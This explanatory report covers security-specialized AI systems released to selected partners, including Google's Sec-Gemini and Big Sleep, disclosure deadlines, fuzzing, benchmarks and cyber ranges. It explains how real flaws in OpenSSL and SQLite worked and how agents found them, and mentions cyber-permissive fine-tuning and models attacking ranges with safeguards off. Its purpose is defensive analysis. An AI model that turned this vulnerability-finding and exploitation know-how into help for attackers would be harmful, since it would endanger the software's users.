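# Security-specialized AI models and agents released only to selected partners

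## Finding software flaws with AI, and the forms of restricted release

Security-specialized AI systems are models, or programs built around models, that find, analyse or repair flaws in software. Since 2023 several developers, chiefly Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have built such systems and released them first, or only, to organisations they selected. They most often explain this by saying that the ability is dual-use, meaning that a system that can find a flaw for a program's maintainers can also find it for an attacker.

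### One bug, from discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something its owners do not allow. In late 2025, OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large part of the internet runs on, had a vulnerability called a buffer overflow. A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for a piece of data. It overflows when the program copies in more than it can hold, and the surplus overwrites whatever is next to it. Here the data was an initialization vector, a short value sent with an encrypted message so that the same text never encrypts the same way twice. OpenSSL set aside 16 bytes for it. As the security company AISLE explains in *OpenSSL Stack Overflow*, the code took the value's length from the incoming message without checking that it fit in 16 bytes, so whoever wrote the message could decide how far the data overflowed.

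AISLE's automated system found the flaw when it was still a zero-day, meaning OpenSSL's developers did not know about it and no fix existed. To show that suspicious code is a real vulnerability, the finder has to demonstrate that an outsider can reach the code and trigger the fault, usually with a proof of concept, a small input that makes the program misbehave. Without that step, many reports turn out to be false positives, which describe no real vulnerability and take time to rule out. In this case, an oversized value in an encrypted email was enough to cause the crash, and the sender needs no secret because OpenSSL copies the value before it checks any key.

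An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. One that runs the attacker's own code on the victim's machine would have been much harder to build, because compilers put secret marker values next to buffers to detect overflows and operating systems shuffle memory addresses. AISLE judged that an attacker would probably need a second flaw to leak those values. OSV's public database entry, *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), still gives the bug 8.8 out of 10, a score that reflects the possibility of a full takeover. When developers announce thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, the count therefore doesn't show how many can be used in working break-ins.

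According to Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE reported the bug privately on 14 December 2025. Such reports go to an open-source project's maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who are responsible for its code. Igor Ustinov developed the patch, the code change that fixes the vulnerability. On 6 January OpenSSL reserved a number for the bug in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. It published the advisory and the repaired versions on 27 January, 44 days after the report. Two weeks later Jan Lübbe, an engineer at another company, noticed that a second type of message also triggered the overflow. OpenSSL corrected its advisory but did not change which versions it told people to install.

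Most users were still exposed on 27 January because Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat, SUSE and many others distribute their own copies of OpenSSL, and each had to pass the fix along. Willis (2025) of Google's Project Zero points out that, for users, a vulnerability is fixed only once the update is on their device. The time between the release of a fix and its installation is called the "patch gap".

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day convention

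AISLE and OpenSSL followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes details only after a fix or a set period. Vendors long chose that period. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, describes how its researchers worked that way for over a decade, during which many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team then switched to a 90-day deadline, after which it published whether or not a fix existed, and many others adopted the same deadline. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws the team reported in time. The deadline was seven days for flaws that attackers were already using.

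Project Zero used to defend publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that turning one of its reports into a reliable attack took so much skill that anyone capable of it could have found other flaws anyway. AI has weakened that argument, and the team has changed its rules. Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers can work out a bug from its patch almost immediately. From 13 November 2026, Project Zero publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them to the vendor, with almost no exceptions. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero is shortening it gradually because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose flaws they could not yet fix in time.

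Three days later, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut its own 90-day deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. It argues that if one model can find a bug, another probably will too, so the bug can no longer be expected to stay secret for three months. The OpenSSL bug's 44 days were well within the old 90-day limit, but would have just fitted Anthropic's new 30-day limit with the 14-day extension that the company may grant to a maintainer who is making progress.

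The two policies also differ on what to do after a patch comes out. Anthropic will generally withhold full technical details for another 30 days so that users can update. Silvanovich thinks such a delay creates "a false sense of secrecy", since the patch itself reveals the bug. If that is right, the delay mostly keeps information from defenders, who have less time than attackers to analyze patches.

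### What fuzzing misses and what a model adds

Automated bug-finding is much older than language models. One method, fuzzing, feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. Testers usually combine it with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program with an error report as soon as it accesses memory it should not. Fuzzing works very well on memory errors that many different inputs can reach. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) credits Google's OSS-Fuzz service with finding more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects since 2016. But fuzzing is slow (the paper cites a median of 324 days for fuzzers to reveal a flaw in OSS-Fuzz projects), and it tends to miss logic errors that cause no crash, such as a permission check that lets the wrong person through.

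It also misses memory errors that need an unlikely sequence of events. CGIF, a library for GIF images, relied on compressed data being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. But GIF compression builds a table of recurring patterns and inserts a "clear" marker when the table fills up. An input designed to force this can come out larger than it went in and overflow the buffer. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described how the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.6 found this flaw and used its understanding of the algorithm to construct such an input. They note that tests could have run every line and every branch of CGIF without triggering the flaw.

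In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, the model first tried fuzzing and then reading the code, both without success. It then searched the project's change history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function but lacked the fix. One of these calls crashed the program. Human researchers often use this method, which a fuzzer cannot carry out.

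Carlini and colleagues had validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities by then, and people confirmed each one in the first round. They chose their published examples to show the model's advantages and searched only for memory corruption, because crashes are easy to verify. The work is therefore good evidence that a model finds bugs that fuzzers miss, but weak evidence about logic flaws. Neither method replaces the other, since the model had fuzzers and debuggers among its tools.

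Published totals count findings at different stages of this work. In the glossary to its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) uses "candidates" for every crash or suspicion the model produced, before anyone has checked it. The "true positive rate" covers only findings that an outside security firm has reviewed, so a rate of 90% would not directly measure how many of the unreviewed candidates are real. The rate also counts duplicates and bugs the maintainer declined to fix as real.

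### Three ways to specialize a system

The lightest method is to connect a general model to security data, such as current records of vulnerabilities and attackers, so it can look up information that wasn't in its training. Google's Sec-Gemini worked this way.

A second method is to build an agent, a model that works through many steps by itself and uses tools such as a debugger or code search. OpenAI's Aardvark is an example. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, instructions, memory and checks. The harness can account for much of a bug-finding agent's value, for instance by rerunning every suspected crash before a human sees it.

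Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on chosen examples. Developers may use it to make the model more skilled at security work, or to make it cyber-permissive, meaning that it refuses fewer security requests than the public version. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber is an example.

These methods can be combined, but some are easier to restrict than others. Anyone with access to a good general model can try to copy a data connection or a harness. Fine-tuning requires the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the developer's permission. Sometimes no specialization is necessary. Carlini's team gave Claude standard tools, with no custom harness or special instructions. Once a general model can find flaws this way, a developer worried about that ability has to restrict the model itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

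### Benchmarks and cyber ranges

Developers justify many of these decisions with test scores, and two kinds of test are especially common. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In its main task, an agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the patch, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts if it crashes the old version but not the patched one. The best systems scored about 20% when Wang and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, and scores have since risen.

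A high CyberGym score shows that a system can reproduce memory errors from a description, mainly in C and C++ code, but not that it can find them unaided or turn them into attacks. Newer benchmarks test those abilities. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 cases in which an agent must build a working exploit, and *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 in which it must find a flaw, prove it exists and patch it.

A cyber range is a simulated network for a model to attack. Ranges test whether a model can sustain a long operation, which single puzzles cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step route from first entry to full control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The range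 had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. By December, two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off had beaten a much harder range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had not planted a route into that range.

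### Who gets access

A restricted release gives access only to organisations or people whom the developer or a government has chosen or approved. In the most restricted form, the developer runs the tool itself and shares only the findings. For example, maintainers of critical open-source projects can apply to Anthropic's OSS Scanner, and Anthropic scans their code for free and sends them the results. The maintainers do not operate the model as part of this programme.

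In an invited beta, selected partners use the system themselves. Anthropic's Project Glasswing also gave selected partners access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its launch partners included 12 large technology firms, among them Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, according to *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A vetted tier is open to applicants who can show who they are and what they do. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber accepts companies and independent security professionals this way, and Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program.

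Finally, a government can approve the list of users, as happened in the United States after a June 2026 order. IAPS argues for a government role because developers cannot see classified threat intelligence, and because federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved in the companies' own programmes. Officials can also choose badly, and approval takes time that a maintainer with a 30-day deadline may not have.

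*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposed matching the restriction to the risk, on a scale from "Promote Access" through "Manage Access" to "Deny by Default". Defenders have priority at every point on the scale.

### Why restrict, and how to tell

Developers can have at least four reasons for a limited release, and they do not always give the real one, or all of them.

A developer may restrict release because the product is immature. In that case, one would expect the developer to ask partners for corrections, discuss false positives, and widen access when the error rate falls. Strict identity checks would be odd, because the developer of an unreliable tool needs patient users more than trustworthy ones.

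Limited capacity may be a reason for restricting release. If computing power is short, quotas, waiting lists and high prices should affect every use of the model, not only security work. There can also be a shortage of people to handle the reported flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight, according to its dashboard (2026). Wider access to the model would not by itself reduce that backlog.

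Commercial advantage is harder to detect as a motive for restricting release. Scarcity attracts attention, and Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* describes OpenAI and the French company Mistral offering their own counterparts to large organisations. The list of partners reveals little about the motive, because the firms with the most widely used software are both the most useful defenders to equip and the most valuable customers to win. Better evidence is whether volunteers with no budget get access, and whether the developer keeps the limits once a rival sells an equally capable product to anyone.

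Restrictions motivated by fear of misuse should instead come with identity checks, logs of what users do, a public version that refuses the same requests, and limits based on measured ability. They should also be temporary, since they lose their purpose when anyone can download a comparable model. In July 2026 AISI put the best downloadable models four to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks, and described the gap as time for defenders to prepare. The delay only helps if defenders use it. A Lawfare article compares access restrictions to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years while many elderly people went unvaccinated, and ended in a wave of deaths. A developer who restricts a model for safety should therefore also work to get fixes and tools to the small projects and under-resourced organisations that don't have access.

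## Google's Sec-Gemini and the first security assistants, 2023 to 2025

The first security models that large companies released to selected customers were assistants for the analysts who defend an organisation's network, rather than tools for finding new vulnerabilities. These analysts spend much of the day reading alerts, looking up attackers and searching logs of computer activity. Microsoft and Google each announced an assistant in spring 2023, less than a month apart, and both companies started with a small group of users.

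### Sec-PaLM and Security Copilot

Microsoft announced the first of these assistants, Security Copilot, on 28 March 2023. It combined OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 with Microsoft's own security model (Microsoft, 2023). When an analyst typed a question in plain English, the system added data from the customer's Microsoft security products and from Microsoft's threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. It answered in text or code, such as a log search in Microsoft's query language. Analysts also used it to summarise incidents and to work out what a suspicious script did.

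Security Copilot spent its first months in a private preview. An Early Access Program followed on 19 October 2023 (Mukherjee, 2023, *Security Copilot with Microsoft Intune*). Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces wider availability of AI-powered Security Copilot* describes the programme as invitation-only. Microsoft opened it to "qualified customers" and told them to ask their sales representative about the qualifications. It did not present Security Copilot as a dangerous technology. Microsoft sold the product on a pay-as-you-go basis from 1 April 2024, so the restricted period lasted about a year.

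Greg Peterson of Avanade, an early customer and a consultancy that Microsoft and Accenture founded, told Microsoft that the assistant might give senior analysts a new way to look at a problem and would help junior ones "bridge the skills gap". Preview customers surveyed by Microsoft reported saving up to 40% of their analysts' time on basic tasks such as investigating incidents, and 60% or more on chores such as writing reports. The 40% figure is a best case, and Microsoft was surveying customers about a product it sells. A later study of analysts new to the job is somewhat better evidence because it measured their work, though Microsoft was again reporting on its own product. It said that those using Security Copilot gave 44% more accurate answers and were 26% faster.

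*Supercharging security with generative AI* (Potti, 2023) announced Google's counterpart, Sec-PaLM, on 24 April. Google had fine-tuned its language model PaLM for security. In CRN's *Google Cloud Debuts Security-Focused Generative AI Platform*, a Google engineer said the training data included public vulnerability records, security code, and material from Google's own businesses, such as malware data from its file-checking service VirusTotal and reports from Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins and that Google had bought the year before.

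Google offered Sec-PaLM to customers through its other products. VirusTotal used it to explain what a suspicious script would do, and that feature was open in preview from the first day. Google planned other features, including one that would let customers question billions of logged events in ordinary language and another that would turn a diagram of possible attack routes into a written explanation. It planned to give these to "trusted testers" over the following months and then release them in wider previews that summer. Accenture was the first partner on the platform. Potti justified the effort by arguing that most people responsible for security are not specialists and have too much to do. In making that case, he gave no indication that the order of release reflected more than the usual caution with new software.

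### What live data added to Gemini

A fine-tuned model lacks information about attacks that happen after its training ends, and security analysts care most about attacks from the past few weeks. *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025) introduced Sec-Gemini v1 on 4 April 2025. The system connected Google's general model Gemini to sources that Google keeps up to date, including Google Threat Intelligence (the company's collection of information on attackers and malware), Mandiant's reporting, and OSV (Google's public database of open-source vulnerabilities). Google intended it for tracing the cause of an incident, analysing threats and judging how much a vulnerability matters.

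The announcement's example is about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state that broke into several American telephone companies. The break-ins became news only in autumn 2024, so a model with older training data could easily mistake the name for a storm's. Sec-Gemini recognised it as a group of attackers and used Mandiant's data to describe the group in detail. Bursztein and Tishchenko note that not all models recognise the name. When asked about the vulnerabilities mentioned in that description, Sec-Gemini took the technical details from OSV and used Mandiant's data to relate the flaws to the attackers.

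That last step is the most useful because it helps defenders decide what to fix first. Most organisations have more unpatched flaws than they can fix in a week, and the OpenSSL bug showed that a severity score is a poor guide to priority. A defender at a telephone company who learns that a known group is breaking into such companies through a particular flaw knows to patch that flaw first.

Still, the example demonstrates looking things up more than reasoning. An analyst with the same sources could have assembled the same answer more slowly. Sec-Gemini is also limited by gaps in its data, so it could describe a group that Mandiant has never written about no better than an older model could describe Salt Typhoon.

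It isn't entirely clear how much of Sec-Gemini's knowledge came from lookups and how much from extra training. In CyberScoop's *Google hopes its experimental AI model can unearth new security use cases*, Elie Bursztein, who led the research, said the system could take account of a patch released in the past few days, which suggests a lookup. But when discussing hallucination, in which a language model invents facts or citations, he said that Google constantly trained Sec-Gemini on "very precise data" from its threat intelligence and other sources, and curated that data heavily. He added that there was "no one magic trick." The connection to live data distinguished the system, but Google probably did some fine-tuning as well.

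### What the two benchmarks measure

Google launched Sec-Gemini with scores on two parts of CTIBench, a threat intelligence benchmark with 5,483 items, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench*. One part, CTI-MCQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about threats, detection and countermeasures, and the field's standards and good practices. Google reported that Sec-Gemini beat other models on CTI-MCQ, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, by at least 11%.

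On the other part, CTI-Root Cause Mapping, the reported lead was at least 10.5%. In this task, a model reads the description of a known vulnerability and names the type of mistake behind it, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public, numbered catalogue of such types. *CTIArena* (2025), a later benchmark with the same kind of task, has a sample question about the flaw CVE-2025-52988. The right answer is CWE-78, where a program passes outside text to the operating system without neutralising characters that the system would treat as commands.

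Bursztein and Tishchenko credit both leads to the data sources they had connected. A rival with the same databases might have done just as well, and the announcement includes no such comparison, so it is hard to tell how good the underlying model was. The root-cause scores are also hard to interpret because public vulnerability records often list the CWE number, and a system that can search them may find the answer instead of working it out. They do not discuss whether they prevented this.

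Even a perfectly fair win would be weak evidence about daily security work. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gives a realistic case in which a healthcare network notices suspicious outgoing traffic to newly registered web domains associated with QakBot, a family of malware. The security team starts with its proxy logs, which record the outside sites its computers have contacted, and uses them to fill in the details of the event. It has to decide which of a great many records matter, whether this is an attack at all, and which machines to disconnect, perhaps including ones that doctors are using. CTI-MCQ questions, by contrast, come with a list of possible answers, and a wrong choice lowers the score by only a fraction of a point.

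Root-cause mapping likewise starts after someone has done much of the hard work by finding the flaw, confirming it and writing a description. Neither test requires a model to discover a vulnerability or build an exploit, so high scores on them are not evidence that Sec-Gemini would have been much help to an attacker.

### Who could apply, and Google's reason for the limit

Google made Sec-Gemini v1 free to "select organizations, institutions, professionals, and NGOs for research purposes". Anyone could request early access through an online form. Marianna Tishchenko, the product manager, told CyberScoop that Google would work with non-governmental and academic organisations on non-commercial research, and Bursztein expected the first group to number in the dozens.

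Bursztein and Tishchenko wrote that they were offering the model to selected groups because tilting the balance towards defenders would require the security community to work together. They mentioned neither misuse nor identity checks. Bursztein was franker with CyberScoop about how little Google knew. Asked whether security staff would use Sec-Gemini during a live attack, he replied, "we are as curious as you to know that." Google wanted to see what people did with the system, whether it worked for them and where it failed, and then refine it. Developers behave this way when a product is immature, and there is little reason to doubt the explanation.

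Google may also have had a commercial reason, though neither Bursztein nor Tishchenko gave one. The company sells much of the same information. Google Cloud's *Answer Threat Intelligence questions with Gemini* explains that customers of its paid security operations product can ask Gemini about a group of attackers by name, but only the most expensive edition includes full access to Mandiant and VirusTotal data. A free Sec-Gemini that any company could use for everyday work would have undercut that product, and Google avoided this by limiting Sec-Gemini to research.

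Outside reactions were mostly favorable but had little substance. Casey Ellis, of the bug-hunting company Bugcrowd, thought combining Mandiant's intelligence with OSV could "significantly reduce the time analysts spend piecing together disparate data sources". Ellis also called the early release to testers a smart way to gather feedback and build trust, but warned companies against replacing their security staff with such tools. In comments to CyberScoop, Ellis cited the benchmark scores and data sources, not experience with the model. InfoQ (2025) and SecurityWeek repeated the Salt Typhoon example and Google's test results. BetaNews' *Google launches Sec-Gemini v1 AI model to improve cybersecurity defense* (2025) included a sarcastic remark ("Because AI makes everything better, right?") before acknowledging that this was more than a repackaged chatbot.

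### From answering questions to reading logs

The most substantial thing Google is known to have built with Sec-Gemini is an agent for Timesketch, its open-source tool for digital forensics, the work of reconstructing what an intruder did. Walker (2025) announced on 15 July 2025, in *A summer of security*, that Google was adding the agent.

Such an investigation can involve hundreds of millions of log records in hundreds of formats, some of which the investigator may never have seen. Existing software converts the records into a common form and arranges them on a timeline. A person then has to find the few that belong to the attack and follow the intruder from the first entry to the other machines on the network, which sometimes takes weeks. *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* (Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer, 2025) describes an agent that does the first pass by itself.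 It searches the timeline for signs of a break-in without a list of known attack patterns, and explains why each record it picks out matters. A panel in Timesketch shows these findings to the investigator, who can check them and continue from there.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the agent on data from 100 real computer systems that attackers had compromised, a task far closer to an analyst's job than a multiple-choice test is. Their summary reports "high recall and precision", meaning that the agent found most of the relevant records and that most of the records it flagged were relevant, but it gives no figures for either. The figures matter because even a low error rate can produce far more false leads than real ones. If 200 records out of 100 million belonged to the attack, an agent that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others would produce about 10,000 false leads.

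In August 2025 a much larger group could try Sec-Gemini. Google and Airbus ran a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in which participants solved security puzzles with the help of AI, and Sec-Gemini was one of several assistants they could choose. *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33* (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025) reports that nearly 500 people completed the introductory challenges, and that 23% of participants had never used AI for security before. Among those who answered Google's survey question about Sec-Gemini, 77% found it very or extremely helpful. Bursztein and Tishchenko do not give the number who answered, or ratings for the other assistants, so the result can't show whether Sec-Gemini was more useful than an ordinary chatbot.

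Much less is public about the selected testers. No named organisation appears to have published an account of using Sec-Gemini under the early access programme, and Google does not seem to have released partner results or a list of testers. Bursztein had told CyberScoop that the intent was "to have lessons learned that we can share". After the contest, Google said it was already using some of the participants' feedback in the next iteration and would publish more of what it had learned. Microsoft's surveys had faults, but early Security Copilot customers did give their opinions of it by name.

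Google seems not to have released a second numbered version of Sec-Gemini, though it continued the project. It published software kits that let programmers connect their own tools to the model. Anyone can download the code, but running it against Google's service requires a Sec-Gemini key (PyPI, *Sec-Gemini Python SDK*). Bursztein was the guest on a Google podcast on 19 January 2026. Metacast's *Why DeepMind Built a Security LLM Sec-Gemini* (2026) lists topics including the model's strengths, how Google assesses them, and where it outperforms a general model. Six months after the podcast, Google announced a new fine-tuned security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented it as an affordable answer to AI agents that find vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them.

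## Big Sleep, an agent Google kept in-house, from 2024

Big Sleep is an agent that has found vulnerabilities in some of the most widely used open-source software. It came out of work that researchers in Google's Project Zero began in mid-2023 to get a language model to find new flaws, which is harder than helping analysts understand known ones, as Sec-Gemini did. Google ran Big Sleep itself and sent the results to the people who had to fix the bugs.

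### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand (2024) described the first version in June 2024. They named it Naptime because it might one day let them nap while it did their jobs. They were partly reacting to CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark in which a model was given the source code of a small program and had to find an input that would break it. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning or trying anything. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand thought the tests were unrealistically hard, since people find vulnerabilities by forming a theory, testing it and revising it.

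Naptime gave the model four tools. A code browser let it read any function and find every place that used that function. It could run Python scripts to do exact arithmetic or build complicated inputs. A debugger let it run the target program, pause at a chosen line and inspect the values there. A reporter let it give up or declare success, and if it declared success, a separate controller checked whether the program had crashed. Glazunov and Brand also ran the model several times on each problem, because they had found it very inefficient at pursuing competing theories in a single session.

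With one attempt per test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 out of 1 on the benchmark's buffer overflow tests using Meta's original instructions, and 0.71 in Naptime. With ten attempts in Naptime, it scored 1.00. The best score on tests of harder memory errors was 0.76, but many of those test programs contained an easy crash that Meta had not intended. Without that crash, the best score fell to 0.58, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given only one attempt, scored slightly lower in Naptime (0.22) than outside it (0.27).

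The benchmark's programs were also small and artificial, and they always contained a bug. Much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look in a large system and working out what an attacker could control, and the benchmark tested neither. Glazunov and Brand said substantial progress was still needed before such tools would matter to researchers' daily work.

### The first SQLite flaw

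Google DeepMind then joined the project, which became Big Sleep. In November 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced the first real-world vulnerability found by the agent, in the database engine SQLite. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The team chose SQLite because another team's AI system had found a less serious bug in it during a US government contest earlier that year.

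The Big Sleep researchers used variant analysis, which means looking for bugs similar to a known one. Claude later did the same in GhostScript. Attackers also use this method, and they kept finding variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Variant analysis is easier for a model because it can start from a specific suspicion instead of an entire codebase. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They gave the agent each remaining change, with its author's description, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain.

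In the successful run, the agent (using Gemini 1.5 Pro) read a large change to how SQLite plans certain queries and identified a possible error in how the code handled some of those queries' conditions. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension missing from its copy of SQLite. The agent searched the code for a substitute, chose a built-in feature called generate_series, and eventually wrote a one-line query that crashed the program.

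The bug was largely unrelated to the change the agent started from. SQLite gives each column in a query a number and uses -1 for the row's built-in ID. The code behind generate_series did not handle the -1, so when a query specified a particular row ID, the code calculated a position of -2 in a short list and wrote to memory before the start of the list. The agent's copy of SQLite had a debugging check that stopped the program at that point. Ordinary copies lack the check, and in the team's tests the write damaged an address the program was about to use, which an attacker could probably have exploited.

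The agent's theory of the flaw was vague until the crash. Afterwards it explained the cause accurately and wrote a summary that the team called almost ready to send. The researchers reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release.

Fuzzing had missed this simple crash mostly because the usual setups for SQLite left out generate_series or used an older version of the code. The researchers then fuzzed the right version for 150 hours of processor time and still missed the bug. They conceded that their fuzzer, AFL, is poorly suited to database queries, and that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as Big Sleep. Finding one bug in a run that people had prepared showed that the method could work, but was little evidence of how often it would.

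### CVE-2025-6965 and the hackers who knew about it

On 15 July 2025, Walker said Big Sleep had discovered a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. He said that only hackers had known about the flaw, that they were about to use it, and that Google had "cut it off beforehand". Google believed no AI agent had directly foiled an attack like this before.

People did much of the work. A Google spokesperson said in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that the company's threat analysts had found traces of hackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify the flaw. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. According to Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a person doing the agent's part would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, knowing that an attack was coming. MITRE's official catalogue entry,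 *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

The flaw could corrupt memory when a query contained more aggregate terms, such as sums or counts, than available columns. SQLite fixed it in late June. Google called it critical, but its score in the entry is 7.2 out of 10, or "high", and an attack is rated as complex to carry out.

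It is difficult to check whether an attack was really imminent. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to give the publication technical details, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no SQLite flaws in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. But that catalogue is incomplete, and it would not list the flaw if Google stopped the attack in time. The claim is plausible, but all the evidence for it comes from Google.

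### Twenty reports, then daily checks on Chrome

In a post on 4 August 2025, quoted by Dataconomy (2025), Google's vice president of security, Heather Adkins, announced "the first 20 vulnerabilities" that Google had reported from Big Sleep. They came from a large-scale run, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. The affected software included the video and audio library FFmpeg, the image converter ImageMagick, the Redis database and a set of printer filters. Google rated the flaws' possible impact from low to high and withheld details until there were fixes.

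Google told TechCrunch, in a statement reprinted by Slashdot, that the agent found and reproduced these bugs by itself, but that a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them. Google does not seem to have disclosed how many findings the experts rejected, so Big Sleep's false positive rate is unknown.

Google also does not appear to have published a cumulative total since then. Its most recent figures, in *Stronger with every update* (2026), published on 30 July, are for its Chrome browser. Big Sleep and CodeMender, a Google agent that writes fixes, run every 24 hours on all proposed changes to Chrome's code. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, at least one of them critical.

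In the same post, Google reports fixing 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, but it doesn't attribute them to Big Sleep. Outside researchers had sent a large number of reports that spring. The Chrome team had also built a newer Gemini-based harness, which found a 13-year-old flaw that could have let an attacker read files on a user's computer.

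### What outsiders received, and when

No outside organisation appears to have been given Big Sleep itself. Walker wrote that Google was deploying it to help secure open-source projects, which seems to have meant that Google scanned their code and reported what it found. In March 2026, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) still described Google's use of the agent as internal in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, while inviting open-source projects to apply for Sec-Gemini.

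Google does not seem to have said why it kept the agent in-house. In 2024 the team called its results "highly experimental", which would have been reason enough at the time but is less convincing for a tool that checks Chrome every day. Google may also have feared misuse, but it had already published Naptime's design, which works with any capable model, so an outsider with a good model and enough time could have built something similar. The Big Sleep team also said it wanted to keep the gap between public and private methods as small as possible.

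Big Sleep's closest equivalent to partners was therefore the maintainers who received its reports. Vulners' *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow* (2024), a copy of the first report, appeared under Glazunov's name. It identified the faulty lines and gave the exact version, the crash log and a query that triggered the bug. A maintainer who gets a report this detailed can skip the slow work of reproducing the problem, but still has to write, test and release the fix.

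Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline applied. If maintainers finished a fix early, Google could withhold the details for up to 30 more days while users updated. On 29 July 2025, six days before Adkins's announcement, Willis added a trial step called Reporting Transparency for both Project Zero and Big Sleep. Within about a week of sending a report, Google would announce the recipient, the product, the date it sent the report and the date the 90 days would end, but no technical details.

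Willis wanted to help companies that build other people's code into their products and are often slow to pick up fixes. For example, Siemens was still updating its list of industrial products affected by CVE-2025-6965 in October 2026, more than a year after SQLite fixed the flaw. An early notice tells such companies to watch for an update, but they can do little with it until a fix exists, and meanwhile everyone can see that the maintainer has an unfixed flaw. Willis admitted that the notices might bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to developers whose code nobody else builds on, but thought the benefits outweighed this. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings".

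The trial was still running in November 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* tracks the team's own reports, not Big Sleep's. On 3 November it listed six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix, five of which concerned Google's own Pixel phones and Android. FreeType, an open-source font library, had fixed each of its four listed bugs within four days.

### The dispute with FFmpeg

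FFmpeg converts and plays video and audio in Chrome, Firefox, YouTube, the VLC player and many other products. Volunteers write nearly all of it, and Google had long been reporting bugs to them. By January 2014, fuzzing by two Google researchers had helped produce a thousand fixes, and Google (2014) thanked the developers for their hard work.

FFmpeg was already behind on security issues when Big Sleep's reports arrived. On 8 August 2025 the FFmpeg developer Michael Niedermayer told colleagues in *fuzzer and security issues* (2025) that 17 security vulnerabilities from Google's OSS-Fuzz service were still open. New issues, now including fully AI-generated reports from Big Sleep, seemed to be arriving faster, and they were one reason FFmpeg's next major release was late.

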